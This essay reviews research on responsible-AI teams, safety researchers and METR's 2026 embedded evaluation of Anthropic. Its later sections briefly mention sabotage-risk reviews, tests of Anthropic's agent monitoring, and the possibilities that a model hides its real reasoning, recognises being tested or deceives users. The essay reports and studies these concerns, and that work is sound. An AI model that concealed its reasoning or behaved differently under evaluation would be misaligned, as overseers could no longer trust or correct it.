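The researchers did not see any of these disputes. They spent about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars, so the evidence of obstacles comes almost entirely from people who felt obstructed. Product managers who refused a delay might have said that the concern was weak, and some might have been right. Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023) adds that Ali had predicted decoupling from earlier research before she did the interviews, which is a reason to look for cases that don't fit the prediction. There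 are a few such cases. Some interviewees worked at companies where a mandatory impact assessment could send a sensitive product to a review committee, and they mostly approved of this process.

Two small checks support the authors' findings. They interviewed a director outside the ethics teams, who said that he had never needed to consult the fairness team and that fairness problems rarely surfaced, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias. They also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six replies are too few to generalise from, but this result doesn't depend on the ethics workers' grievances.

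### Who takes the risk

If no procedure can stop a launch, somebody has to object personally. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his former company, left because he expected to be the one who noticed a problem close to a launch, and he would then have had to act as a whistleblower without any protection. Sam said it was risky to be "very loud about putting more brakes on it". Companies tended to judge employees by their contribution to the main metrics, so time spent on an ethical concern could also keep someone from being promoted.

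Ali and colleagues call this the individualisation of risk, and found that it affected people from marginalised groups most. Ayesha, a Black woman, said that people who had experienced discrimination were often the most invested in the work. She felt she had to speak up and then stay diplomatic when the replies reminded her of racist internet threads. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines in 2020.

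Interviews are fairly good evidence of whether employees fear retaliation, because people know when they are afraid. That fear can keep them quiet even at a company that would never have punished them. But the study can't show how often companies retaliated, and it may have missed the most worried employees. Ali contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers.

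Ali's remedies would move some of the burden from individuals to the company. In the Stanford HAI article, she recommends giving ethics teams the authority to require fixes and making reviews compulsory from the start of development. Some of her interviewees suggested bonuses for teams that cancel a product with a serious problem. Ali concedes that compulsory reviews could turn into box-ticking.

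### Fourteen ways to persuade a colleague

Until companies grant that authority, ethics workers have to persuade people. In *RAI Advocacy* (2025), Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 22 people who promote responsible AI at work, only eight of whom had it in their job descriptions. They sorted the responses into five challenges and fourteen strategies.

| Challenge | What advocates said they do |
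|---|---|
| Colleagues know little about responsible AI | Speak up when a relevant topic arises; use alarming or personal examples; build an audience and adapt to it |
| Colleagues don't see how it applies to their product | Show its business value; point to company policy; appeal to values colleagues already hold, such as privacy |
| Colleagues see advocates as opponents | Talk like a partner; stress shared goals; avoid the term "responsible AI"; talk through how the system could go wrong |
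| Nobody is sure what the risks of a product are | Ask people with different expertise; write short, specific documents |
| Nobody is sure how to deal with the risks | Accept small improvements; get help from a network of allies |

Outsiders could easily misread some of these strategies. In the study by Ali and colleagues, an ethics worker called Kate also avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. An observer who searched a company's chat logs for "ethics" would miss much of this work. Conversely, one advocate told a product team that its decision not to run AI on confidential emails was already a responsible AI measure. That may have won the team over, but it relabelled an existing decision.

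Duran and colleagues interviewed advocates but did not observe them, and they acknowledge that interviewees may misremember or present themselves favourably. The fourteen strategies are therefore self-reported, and nobody has tested which ones work. Sixteen of the 22 interviewees worked at the same company as two of the authors. This probably made them more candid (one was very blunt about how little top executives cared), but it may also have made both interviewees and researchers more careful about criticising their employer. The six interviewees from other organisations gave very similar accounts. Many interviewees asked the authors not to name their company, although the paper's first page lists Microsoft as the employer of two of its three authors.

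Advocates found the work exhausting, especially when managers kept turning down their requests. One responded by working mainly with colleagues who already cared. Ali and colleagues also found ethics workers who gave up on indifferent teams. Such choices are understandable, but they may leave the teams most likely to overlook a problem with the least help.

### When everyone supports the principle

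*Beyond the principle-practice gap*, the November 2026 interview study, questions the idea that a company starts with clear principles and then fails to apply them. Its fourteen interviewees built or governed AI systems for combating human trafficking, in police work, charities, research and business. None belonged to a responsible AI team at a technology company. Nearly all of them shared the aim of combating trafficking, so commercial pressure can't explain all the differences in what they did.

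One interviewee's organisation ran a chatbot for people who might be victims of exploitation. Its designers assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder, so the chatbot required no account and cleared a session after two hours of inactivity. Another interviewee investigated trafficking on the dark web and gathered as much personal data as possible, believing that stopping exploitation mattered more than privacy. Both wanted to protect victims, and they worked out how to do so through very different jobs.

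The study treats responsible AI as a situated practice, meaning that people form ethical judgements within particular jobs and institutions. For a concern to affect a system, somebody has to notice it, judge it important, have the means to act on it and get the result built in. One team considered collecting photographs to distinguish workers with similar names. Frontline staff supported the idea, but the team decided against it because the photographs would put workers at too much risk. Someone who examined only the finished tool would not know that the team had considered photographs. An observer at an AI company should therefore also note the tests and safeguards that a team discusses and drops.

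This suggests that decoupling is a better explanation when a product team ignores a clear rule than when two teams sincerely disagree about what the rule requires. But this study also relied on interviewees' accounts, so it can't establish whether a concern dropped out at the point they remembered.

### Why researchers mostly ask

An employee can talk to a researcher by video for an hour without the company having to give the researcher access. To observe the people they interviewed at work, Rakova and colleagues would have needed permission from as many as 19 organisations. Interviews also make it easier to hide who said what, which matters to people who fear for their jobs.

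*Nose to Glass* (2020) argued for more research embedded in AI teams. Companies were making little use of the growing number of responsible AI tools, and one common explanation was that the tools demanded too much effort. The paper argued that a team's willingness to try a tool also depends on the organisation's norms and incentives. Interviews collect individual accounts of work that teams do together, so the paper proposed that researchers spend long periods with teams early in development to see how a practice comes to count as responsible. The researchers would need technical knowledge and a laboratory willing to host them. Until then, they would be outside looking in, as the title suggests. The paper reported no fieldwork of its own.

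For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) had partial access to a technology organisation that wanted to improve its responsible AI processes. In 2023 they observed about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions, taking more than 50 pages of notes because they were not allowed to record. The organisation's governance team had written templates and training materials and coached people in using them. Yet in the project meetings it attended, responsible AI came up once, in passing. A data scientist filling in a template skipped the sections on fairness and validation. According to the interviews, another team completed its templates afterwards to show clients that it had complied.

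The researchers directly observed policy being decoupled from practice when sections were skipped. The single mention of the term is weaker evidence of decoupling, since advocates sometimes avoid it on purpose. The researchers also missed informal conversations, and some of the projects may have been as harmless as the data scientists thought.

Researchers can sometimes get fuller access. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), a researcher joined the daily meetings of engineers and teaching specialists who were developing a language model system, and could read their Slack channels and emails. The company studied in *Engaged AI Governance* checked the manuscript only for confidential information and had no say over the findings.

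### From fairness to severe risks

Teams that test whether a frontier model could help someone attack a power grid have a different job from the people in these studies. The studies may also be partly out of date, since Deng and colleagues report that research since 2023 describes more dedicated roles and more routine fairness testing. But more than 120 of the 161 papers they reviewed, including recent ones, report that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. The review's search terms included "safety" and "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), yet the tasks researchers had examined most often were fairness testing, interpretability and documentation.

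Safety teams at AI labs probably face the same launch pressure and demand for numbers as responsible AI teams. OpenAI gave good metrics more weight than testers' doubts when it updated GPT-4o. Safety teams may have more formal authority, though. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after poor safety results, and few of the ethics workers Ali interviewed could have counted on a decision like that. A test of hacking ability also produces a score that a company can compare with a threshold, whereas engineers often had no agreed target for fairness. But a fairness advocate can show colleagues a screenshot of a real failure, which someone worried about a catastrophe that has never happened can't do.

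*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews from August and September 2025 with people including current and former research scientists at frontier AI companies. The questions covered deployment decisions as well as the automation of AI research and its risks. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes, which is too short to follow a safety objection from the first test result to the launch.

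These studies therefore do not show how often safety teams at frontier companies ask for a delay, how often they get one, or what happens to the person who asked. They also do not show whether reorganisations cause these teams to lose what they have learned about earlier models. A researcher without company access could at least repeat the informal check on product managers by asking engineers at a frontier company whether they know who can stop a release.

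## Fieldwork on AI safety researchers without company access

AI safety researchers do much of their arguing in public, which makes them easier to study from outside than Gusterson's weapons designers. Many people who work on alignment gather on LessWrong, an internet forum for people who want to reason better. Scholars, journalists and members of the field have studied this community through its posts, papers, conferences and parties, without needing a company's permission. These observers can learn what safety researchers believe, who funds them and whom they trust, but they seldom see anyone decide what to do about a bad test result.

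### Forums, forecasts and prizes

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Shazeda Ahmed kept meeting the same close-knit group at AI events. Many of them were interested in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, set up a fund that gave money to this community, and Ahmed wanted to see how the money would affect it. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she had asked her co-authors why the study would matter if the community dissolved a year later. The community kept growing even after Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt.

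Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", which shares values and methods of producing knowledge. They studied four sites that sustain this community: career advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, safety research papers, and prize competitions. Their introduction follows an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, decides to work on risks from AI and takes a job at a company that builds language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the same forums, so the community that gave her a career plan also provides most of the evidence she uses to judge whether the plan is sensible.

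These sites are good places to learn how newcomers arrive and how ideas spread, but none of them is a workplace, so the study can't follow students into the companies. Ahmed's question, which she took from the anthropologist Forsythe, is what people are actually doing when they say they are doing AI. Her second project gets closer to answering it. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, announced a talk in which she would present work in progress on the everyday practices of alignment researchers.

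The community's membership is also hard to define. Some computer science professors took money from Bankman-Fried's fund to get out of a semester's teaching and, according to Ahmed, thought of it as just another grant. Other people wore EA merchandise and told her they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community. Ahmed and her colleagues had seen forum users suggest not mentioning a project's links to EA. A survey would probably have missed this, though she did not tell Hendrix how often it happened.

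The paper appeared in a special issue of *First Monday*. The issue's editors told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had found some of the contributions too negative about the field, so they arranged a more supportive review in which the contributors also commented on each other's work. That is understandable, but people who shared many of the paper's concerns therefore helped to check it. Critics of AI safety often make the same complaint about how that field reviews its own research.

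### How close-knit is it?

A LessWrong post of the abstract and introduction drew three comments, none of which disputed or defended the argument. One reader found the text hard to read and couldn't identify the main point, the poster explained that it wasn't their paper, and the third comment was about formatting.

Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, gives a fuller reply. He directs a centre on law and AI risk and cites Ahmed's paper approvingly on the community's lasting influence. But he thinks the community is too varied for critics to dismiss it as insular, because its members come from many countries and professions and include people who build AI. He gets some of this variety by counting people who have never called themselves members. He also attributes the community's international base to EA chapters around the world, and those chapters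 would help explain how people in distant countries came to hold similar views.

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from people with ties to the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* acknowledges that the publication's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a large donor with EA ties that has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. The article describes a field whose funders and researchers often live near each other, work in the same buildings and date each other. David Krueger, an AI professor, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. They said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. The field's defenders point out that even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper,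 which is a long time in AI.

If insularity weakens the research, we would expect outsiders to check it rarely. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for such checks in ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine discussed their own limitations in some depth, so these researchers were at least willing to criticise their own work. The sample is very small, only one person read the papers, and Navaie did not code ordinary machine learning papers for comparison.

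A close-knit community can still disagree. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on interviews with 17 safety experts about how advanced AI might go wrong and what mistakes the field had made. The interviewer told them to give their own views rather than defer to others. A reader of the LessWrong version, *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture of AI risk?*, noticed that the list of mistakes seemed to come from two camps complaining about each other. One camp wanted the field to be less theoretical and less extreme, while the other wanted more independence from the leading AI companies and more work on policy.

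People may disagree even more than the forums suggest, because some of them keep quiet. For *The Seeker's Game*, a study posted on LessWrong in 2023, the author visited Berkeley that February and asked people in the community, most of them involved in alignment, what they found hard to say. The author formally interviewed fewer than ten people, spoke casually with about 30, and turned the notes into anonymous stories. "Hamlet", a young safety researcher, avoided asking stupid questions because he had come to find mentors and feared they would dismiss him. "Fang" found it hard to think clearly about whether EA was bad, since most of his friends and colleagues belonged to it.

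The author had participants check their stories and recorded whether they still agreed with them at publication. One man no longer endorsed his complaint about how EA recruits members. Few ethnographers report this, and it is a useful warning that an interview records someone's opinion on a particular day. The author also picked some stories because they were surprising, so they can't show how common self-censorship is. In the comments, one reader recognised many of the situations and said the community neglected ethnographic studies.

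The most important detail in these studies for research on safety practice is that Hamlet wouldn't ask a basic question at a party. Someone like that may not ask one in a release meeting either, although a company might have a manager who encourages questions. Ahmed's forum posts could not have revealed this about Hamlet, because he is careful about what he says in public.

### A space between fields

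*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper on the American Sociological Association's annual meeting programme for August 9, 2026, examines what AI safety expertise consists of. It combines three studies. The first identifies four ways technical experiments make speculative risks from rogue AI tangible: behavioural signatures, microcosms, existence proofs and stress tests. An existence proof, for example, might show that a model has deceived its users at least once, but not how often it would do so. The second maps who publishes with whom, and finds that people with mixed credentials connect universities to companies. The third analyses job advertisements to see how organisations describe a job when nobody has settled what it involves.

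Sociologists use "field" to mean an area of activity with its own rewards and its own idea of who counts as an expert. The paper describes AI safety as a "trading zone" between several fields, where universities, companies, non-profits and governments exchange people, money and prestige. It treats the resulting vagueness about what safety work is as productive, rather than as a sign that AI safety is immature or dishonest.

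This may well be true for the researchers, who can collaborate without first agreeing on a definition. The lack of an agreed definition is less obviously good for anyone trying to hold a company to its promises, because the company could describe ordinary product testing as safety work. The three studies also rely on documents, which leave things out. A job advertisement describes the person an organisation wants to hire but not what that person ends up doing, and a list of co-authors doesn't show which of them insisted on a caveat.

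Ahmed and colleagues also write about safety researchers who spread out across companies, universities and policy organisations, but they see one community carrying its ideas into each place. If they are right, a researcher who moves from a non-profit to a company should go on judging evidence in much the same way, whereas if AI safety is a trading zone, she should change what she counts as convincing to suit her new colleagues. Somebody could test this without company access by interviewing the same people before and after they change jobs.

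### Jasmine Sun's off-the-record conversations

Jasmine Sun, a journalist in San Francisco, calls her approach an "anthropology of disruption". She interviews AI researchers and eavesdrops at house parties. For a personal project that she describes as "almost" long-form AI ethnographies, she spoke for an hour at a time with researchers from frontier companies. Some were friends and others were acquaintances or strangers. The conversations were off the record, and she reports them without naming anyone. She explained the project in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to work on AI risk. Qureshi recorded the interview on June 4, 2026.

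Sun asked the researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school and doesn't think much about AI. Almost everyone, whatever their politics, had no idea. They expected AI to displace a great many workers within a few years. Some also thought it had about a ten percent chance of killing everybody, a belief Sun says is not uncommon at these companies. When she asked why they were building it anyway, the more common answer was that AI could end disease and make everything cheap. Others thought somebody would build it regardless, so they might as well help make it safer and earn a stake in the future.

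A man at a conference told Sun he was worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be running the show after machines had surpassed them. If we trust Sun's account, a conversation like this can establish that a view exists, even though the speaker is unnamed. By Becker's standards it is good evidence of what the man was willing to say, because he seems to have volunteered it. It is poor evidence of what people at AI companies think, and Sun herself says that few of them share his view.

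She can't show how common any of these opinions are. She gave no count of her interviews, so "almost everyone" could be eight people or eighty, and a journalist's friends are unlikely to be typical of a company's staff. Because the speakers are anonymous, nobody outside can ask them whether she understood them, though they might not have talked so openly with their names attached.

Qureshi suggested that some of it might be posturing by "tech bros". Sun accepted that talk of a "permanent underclass" is partly an edgy joke, but she looked for signs that people acted on it. A friend doing a doctorate at Berkeley had told her that about half her cohort planned to finish early and join AI companies. This is hearsay, but the university could check it against its records. Sun did much more reporting before she published her *New York Times* essay on the subject, which she says in *Notes on AI,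 Labor, and China* (Sun, 2026) took two and a half months and more than 50 interviews with researchers, economists and people in policy. A journalist can use an off-the-record talk in this way, as a lead to follow until she has something she can defend in print.

Sun studies beliefs because so few people build frontier AI that one person's convictions can affect major decisions. Her examples include Luke Nosek, an investor who backed DeepMind when other investors thought it was crazy to fund a company without a business plan. But an investor can act on a hunch much more freely than an employee can. The ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed also had strong convictions, but launch schedules usually took priority. Safety researchers may therefore act differently when their managers want to ship a product than their statements to Sun about the end of the world would suggest.

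### Journalists inside the companies

A few journalists have gained access to AI companies. Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI's offices in 2019 for *MIT Technology Review*. Her article, published in February 2020, also drew on nearly three dozen interviews, including many with current and former employees, some of whom insisted on anonymity. OpenAI presented itself as open and collaborative, but she described a company that had become secretive and competitive and cared a great deal about its image. She noticed this contrast during her visit, but most of her evidence for it came from interviews that she could have done without access to the offices.

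Gideon Lewis-Kraus wrote about Anthropic for *The New Yorker* in February 2026. He was more interested in what the company's researchers think Claude is, and he conveyed how unsure they were. Technical papers report uncertainty about a result but rarely convey what it is like to work every day on something nobody at the company fully understands. Neither Hao nor Lewis-Kraus took a job for two years at the company they wrote about, as Latour did at the Salk Institute, or tried to follow one release from the first evaluation to the launch.

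Journalists have an advantage over most embedded researchers because they don't normally let a company edit their articles. They also keep talking to people who have left. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed researchers' papers before publication. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, not whether it was right. He said this affected which projects people took on, because nobody wants to spend months on work the company may not clear. Transformer also quotes a former OpenAI researcher who said claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides.

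These are one or two people's accounts, and former employees may have grievances. But if the accounts are right, anyone who studies safety at OpenAI through its published papers misses the projects that researchers never started. To see those, an observer would have to be present when a team chooses what to work on. METR's evaluators had a chance to see some of Anthropic's unpublished work from inside in 2026.

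### How rarely safety research studies people

Two papers from 2026 give some idea of how unusual this kind of fieldwork is. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) asked whether AI safety research addresses harm to Black people. They used language models to sort 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences had accepted between 2020 and 2025, and identified 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics. They also recorded the methods and evidence in each paper, and a paper could have several.

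| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Systems in actual use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Only about 24 safety papers in six years studied people. Most of those people were probably users or test subjects, so even fewer papers, possibly none, must have studied safety researchers at work.

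The true share may be somewhat higher than one percent. The models read only titles and abstracts, so they would have missed a small user study in a technical paper. Silva and Oduro also used a narrow definition of safety, centred on highly capable systems and catastrophic risks. Their ten conferences are also unlikely places to find ethnography. Ahmed's paper came out in a journal, and the sociologists presented theirs at a sociology meeting. Much safety work of any kind seems to be missing from these conferences too. Only 28 of the papers were mainly about scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or keeping control of AI systems, although frontier companies test for several of these before a release. Still, these problems do not easily explain a tenfold difference between safety and ethics at the same conferences.

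In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people in AI safety and ethics about why such work is scarce, and interviewed 17 of them. They recruited most respondents through a conference that attracts both groups. They defined "human research" as any direct collection of data from people about how AI affects them or society, from experiments to fieldwork. Respondents broadly agreed that it was valuable. The main obstacles were time, money and the difficulty of finding participants. Some also felt pressure from mentors or institutions. Technical researchers tended to value human research less and worked less often with people from other disciplines. Even so, several interviewees with technical backgrounds criticised the habit of reducing complicated problems to a single score.

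The respondents probably like human research more than their colleagues do. Bo and colleagues acknowledge this for the interviews, and six of the 17 interviewees had done such research. An ethnographer of safety teams would face all of these obstacles and would also need a company to let her in. The study provides little evidence about gaining company access, because only one interviewee worked in industry.

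## METR's evaluators inside Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 a small team from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) had eleven weeks at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compared with the three days Karen Hao had in OpenAI's offices. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the most advanced AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them.

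METR's staff went to Anthropic as evaluators, to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They weren't doing ethnography or trying to describe how people there work, but they interviewed employees, studied internal records and accepted limits on what they could publish, as an ethnographer would probably have to.

### How METR's access grew

In August 2025 Anthropic sent METR a draft report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a few METR staff read the draft with and without Anthropic's proposed redactions. They discussed it with employees in a shared Slack channel and gave the company a list of assumptions to confirm in writing.

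METR then wanted to compare the written answers with the beliefs of employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published the review, METR had interviewed one person, who largely agreed with the company's answers. The check is sensible, but a single interview provides very little evidence.

METR learned more by asking Anthropic for details. Anthropic had first said that its training put negligible pressure on the models' chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to leave out its real reasons. When METR followed up, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer may have been sincere. People often answer questions about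 their own organisation before they have checked, a problem Becker would have recognised.

In early 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, according to METR's publications list. METR gave Anthropic the resulting 26-page report, but only some of METR's own staff received a copy, with redactions (METR, 2026). Colleagues who saw a redacted report, or none at all, were less able to provide the usual check against capture. METR published more detailed findings in May.

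Anthropic also joined Google, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot assessment covering February 16 to March 16. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise.

METR still did some of its work from outside. In June, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 by running 38 of its hardest software tasks through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model, with a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, so the tasks were too easy to show the limit of its abilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident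 answer would require more time, tests and information from the developer.

The longer assessment ran from August 12 to October 29. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". This made the team embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to that of its staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) says they can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

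### The case for letting evaluators in

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to "pace the frontier". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, says Amodei's first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Amodei also committed Anthropic to stronger outside assessment in the essay. In the same period, the company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

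Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company brought them inside. Anthropic wants the public to be able to hold it accountable for its decisions, but it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. So evaluators see the information and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also hopes outsiders will come to understand its systems as well as its own staff do. It says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess.

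This is a reasonable answer to the problem of secrecy, but a lot depends on how much evidence the evaluators can share. If they can publish only their conclusions, readers can't check the reasoning and have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is still an improvement, because METR has less reason to want a reassuring result.

Another evaluator, Apollo Research, argued for embedding on different grounds. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. By then a company may have been using the model internally for months, and some of the worst risks could arise during that time. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. And many risks depend on the procedures and norms around a model as much as on the model itself. A test score can't show, for example, whether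 anybody reads a monitoring system's alerts. This last argument is very close to an ethnographer's reason for wanting access. Apollo had a stake in the matter, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself.

Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. An ethnographer would have trouble making observations repeatable, because a meeting can't be run again.

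### Eleven weeks of interviews and data

The fullest outside summary of the assessment is Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, and the project took a little over six person-months. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and went through internal data on benchmark results, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that they saw employee surveys and performance data for models that Anthropic had not released. METR took no payment from Anthropic but did receive free tokens, the units in which Anthropic bills the use of its models, and used most of them for data analysis.

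Parts of this resemble ethnographic fieldwork. The team stayed for months and combined different kinds of evidence. If a researcher said that Claude now wrote most of her experiments, the team could compare this with the figures on AI use, a simple form of triangulation. They had come openly as METR, so staff knew why they were there. Their role was probably between observer-as-participant and participant-as-observer, two of the four roles Raymond Gold described.

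Observation seems to be missing as a source of evidence. Bot Mutiny and Lorica list interviews, surveys and data, but they mention no field notes and no meetings that the team attended to observe. METR's staff may well have learned things informally, but an ethnographer would have recorded those things as evidence. She would also have let her questions change as she learned what the employees cared about, whereas METR had a particular quantity to estimate.

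METR also studied a different subject, how fast Anthropic was improving its models. That speed matters a great deal for safety, but it is not safety practice. The part of the plan closest to safety practice was a check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

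METR disclosed the change, so readers at least know that the question came up. METR did not have an answer yet, so Anthropic can't have been suppressing one, although it may have had a fair idea of what the answer would be. A gatekeeper can limit a study in this way without redacting anything. If the check had never been part of an agreed plan, outsiders would probably not have heard of it.

Lorica points out that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. This is slightly at odds with the phrase "employee-like access", but Anthropic announced that arrangement only in October, in the tenth week of the assessment, so METR may not have had that level of access from August onwards.

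### The estimate and its uncertainty

METR concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main measurement behind this is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain that drop, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks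 than its competitors' are.

METR also guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year on a hypothetical index. At 1.9 times the old rate they would gain 19, and on the simplest reading, AI would account for about seven of the nine extra points. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

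The interviews mattered more for learning what AI could not yet do. METR found that AI could not make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described "signs of life" that suggested to METR such contributions might come soon. A benchmark score wouldn't have revealed this, because it measures the finished model and not how people made it. But fifteen or so interviewees can't represent a whole company, and a researcher who works with a tool every day may be too impressed by it or too used to its faults.

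Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models already score close to the maximum. Most of them also consist of tasks with clear answers, while much of the work at an AI company requires judgment, such as deciding whether a worrying test result is real or a bug.

The estimate began to lose its caveats as it was repeated, much as Latour and Woolgar would have expected. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story from the day of publication, summarises the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. The story attributes the claim to a source, which makes it a type 3 statement, but the summary omits the words "likely" and "well-specified tasks". Brinsa mentions another easily missed qualification, that most, but not all, of the METR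 staff who worked on the assessment held this view.

### What Anthropic could redact

METR worked under different terms at different times, so readers could easily assume that the terms of one arrangement applied to the report from another.

| Work | What METR had | What the company could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review, August to October 2025 | Drafts, written answers, one staff interview | Anthropic reviewed the text under a nondisclosure agreement and changed nothing |
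| Acceleration assessment and companion review, both published November 5, 2026 | Interviews, internal data, a private version of Anthropic's Risk Report | Any non-public information |
| Employee-like access for six people, announced October 15, 2026 | Company equipment, workspace, internal tools and systems | Certain sensitive information, with no veto over publishing the risk analysis |

The November reports have the broadest wording on redaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic could redact anything non-public. In return, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. A company that can't stop a report but can remove any non-public fact still has a good deal of control over how convincing the report is.

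Anthropic made extensive use of its right to redact in this case. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but it said that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. Readers therefore can't see most of the evidence that did most to persuade METR, though this doesn't mean that Anthropic redacted most of the report or most of the evidence METR examined.

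A table in the report lists what METR could and could not discuss. The omitted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

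That reliance matters more because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about it. Another competent team might have settled on 1.5 from the same material. METR's table partly substitutes for the "natural history" that Becker wanted researchers to publish, since it at least shows readers which stages of the evidence they can't see.

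According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from helping rival developers move faster. This is believable, because a rival that knew how much Anthropic had gained from better algorithms, and where its researchers were stuck, would have a better idea of what to work on. But a company would also want to hide this information for ordinary commercial reasons, and readers can't tell which reason applied to a given passage. In 2025 Anthropic had asked METR to comment on its redactions to the sabotage report. METR found them fairly small and thought they struck a reasonable balance between competition and transparency.

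On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic to ask for a full version of the redacted report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, says that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions but can't provide the unredacted report or the omitted information. She accepts that withholding them makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and calls this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

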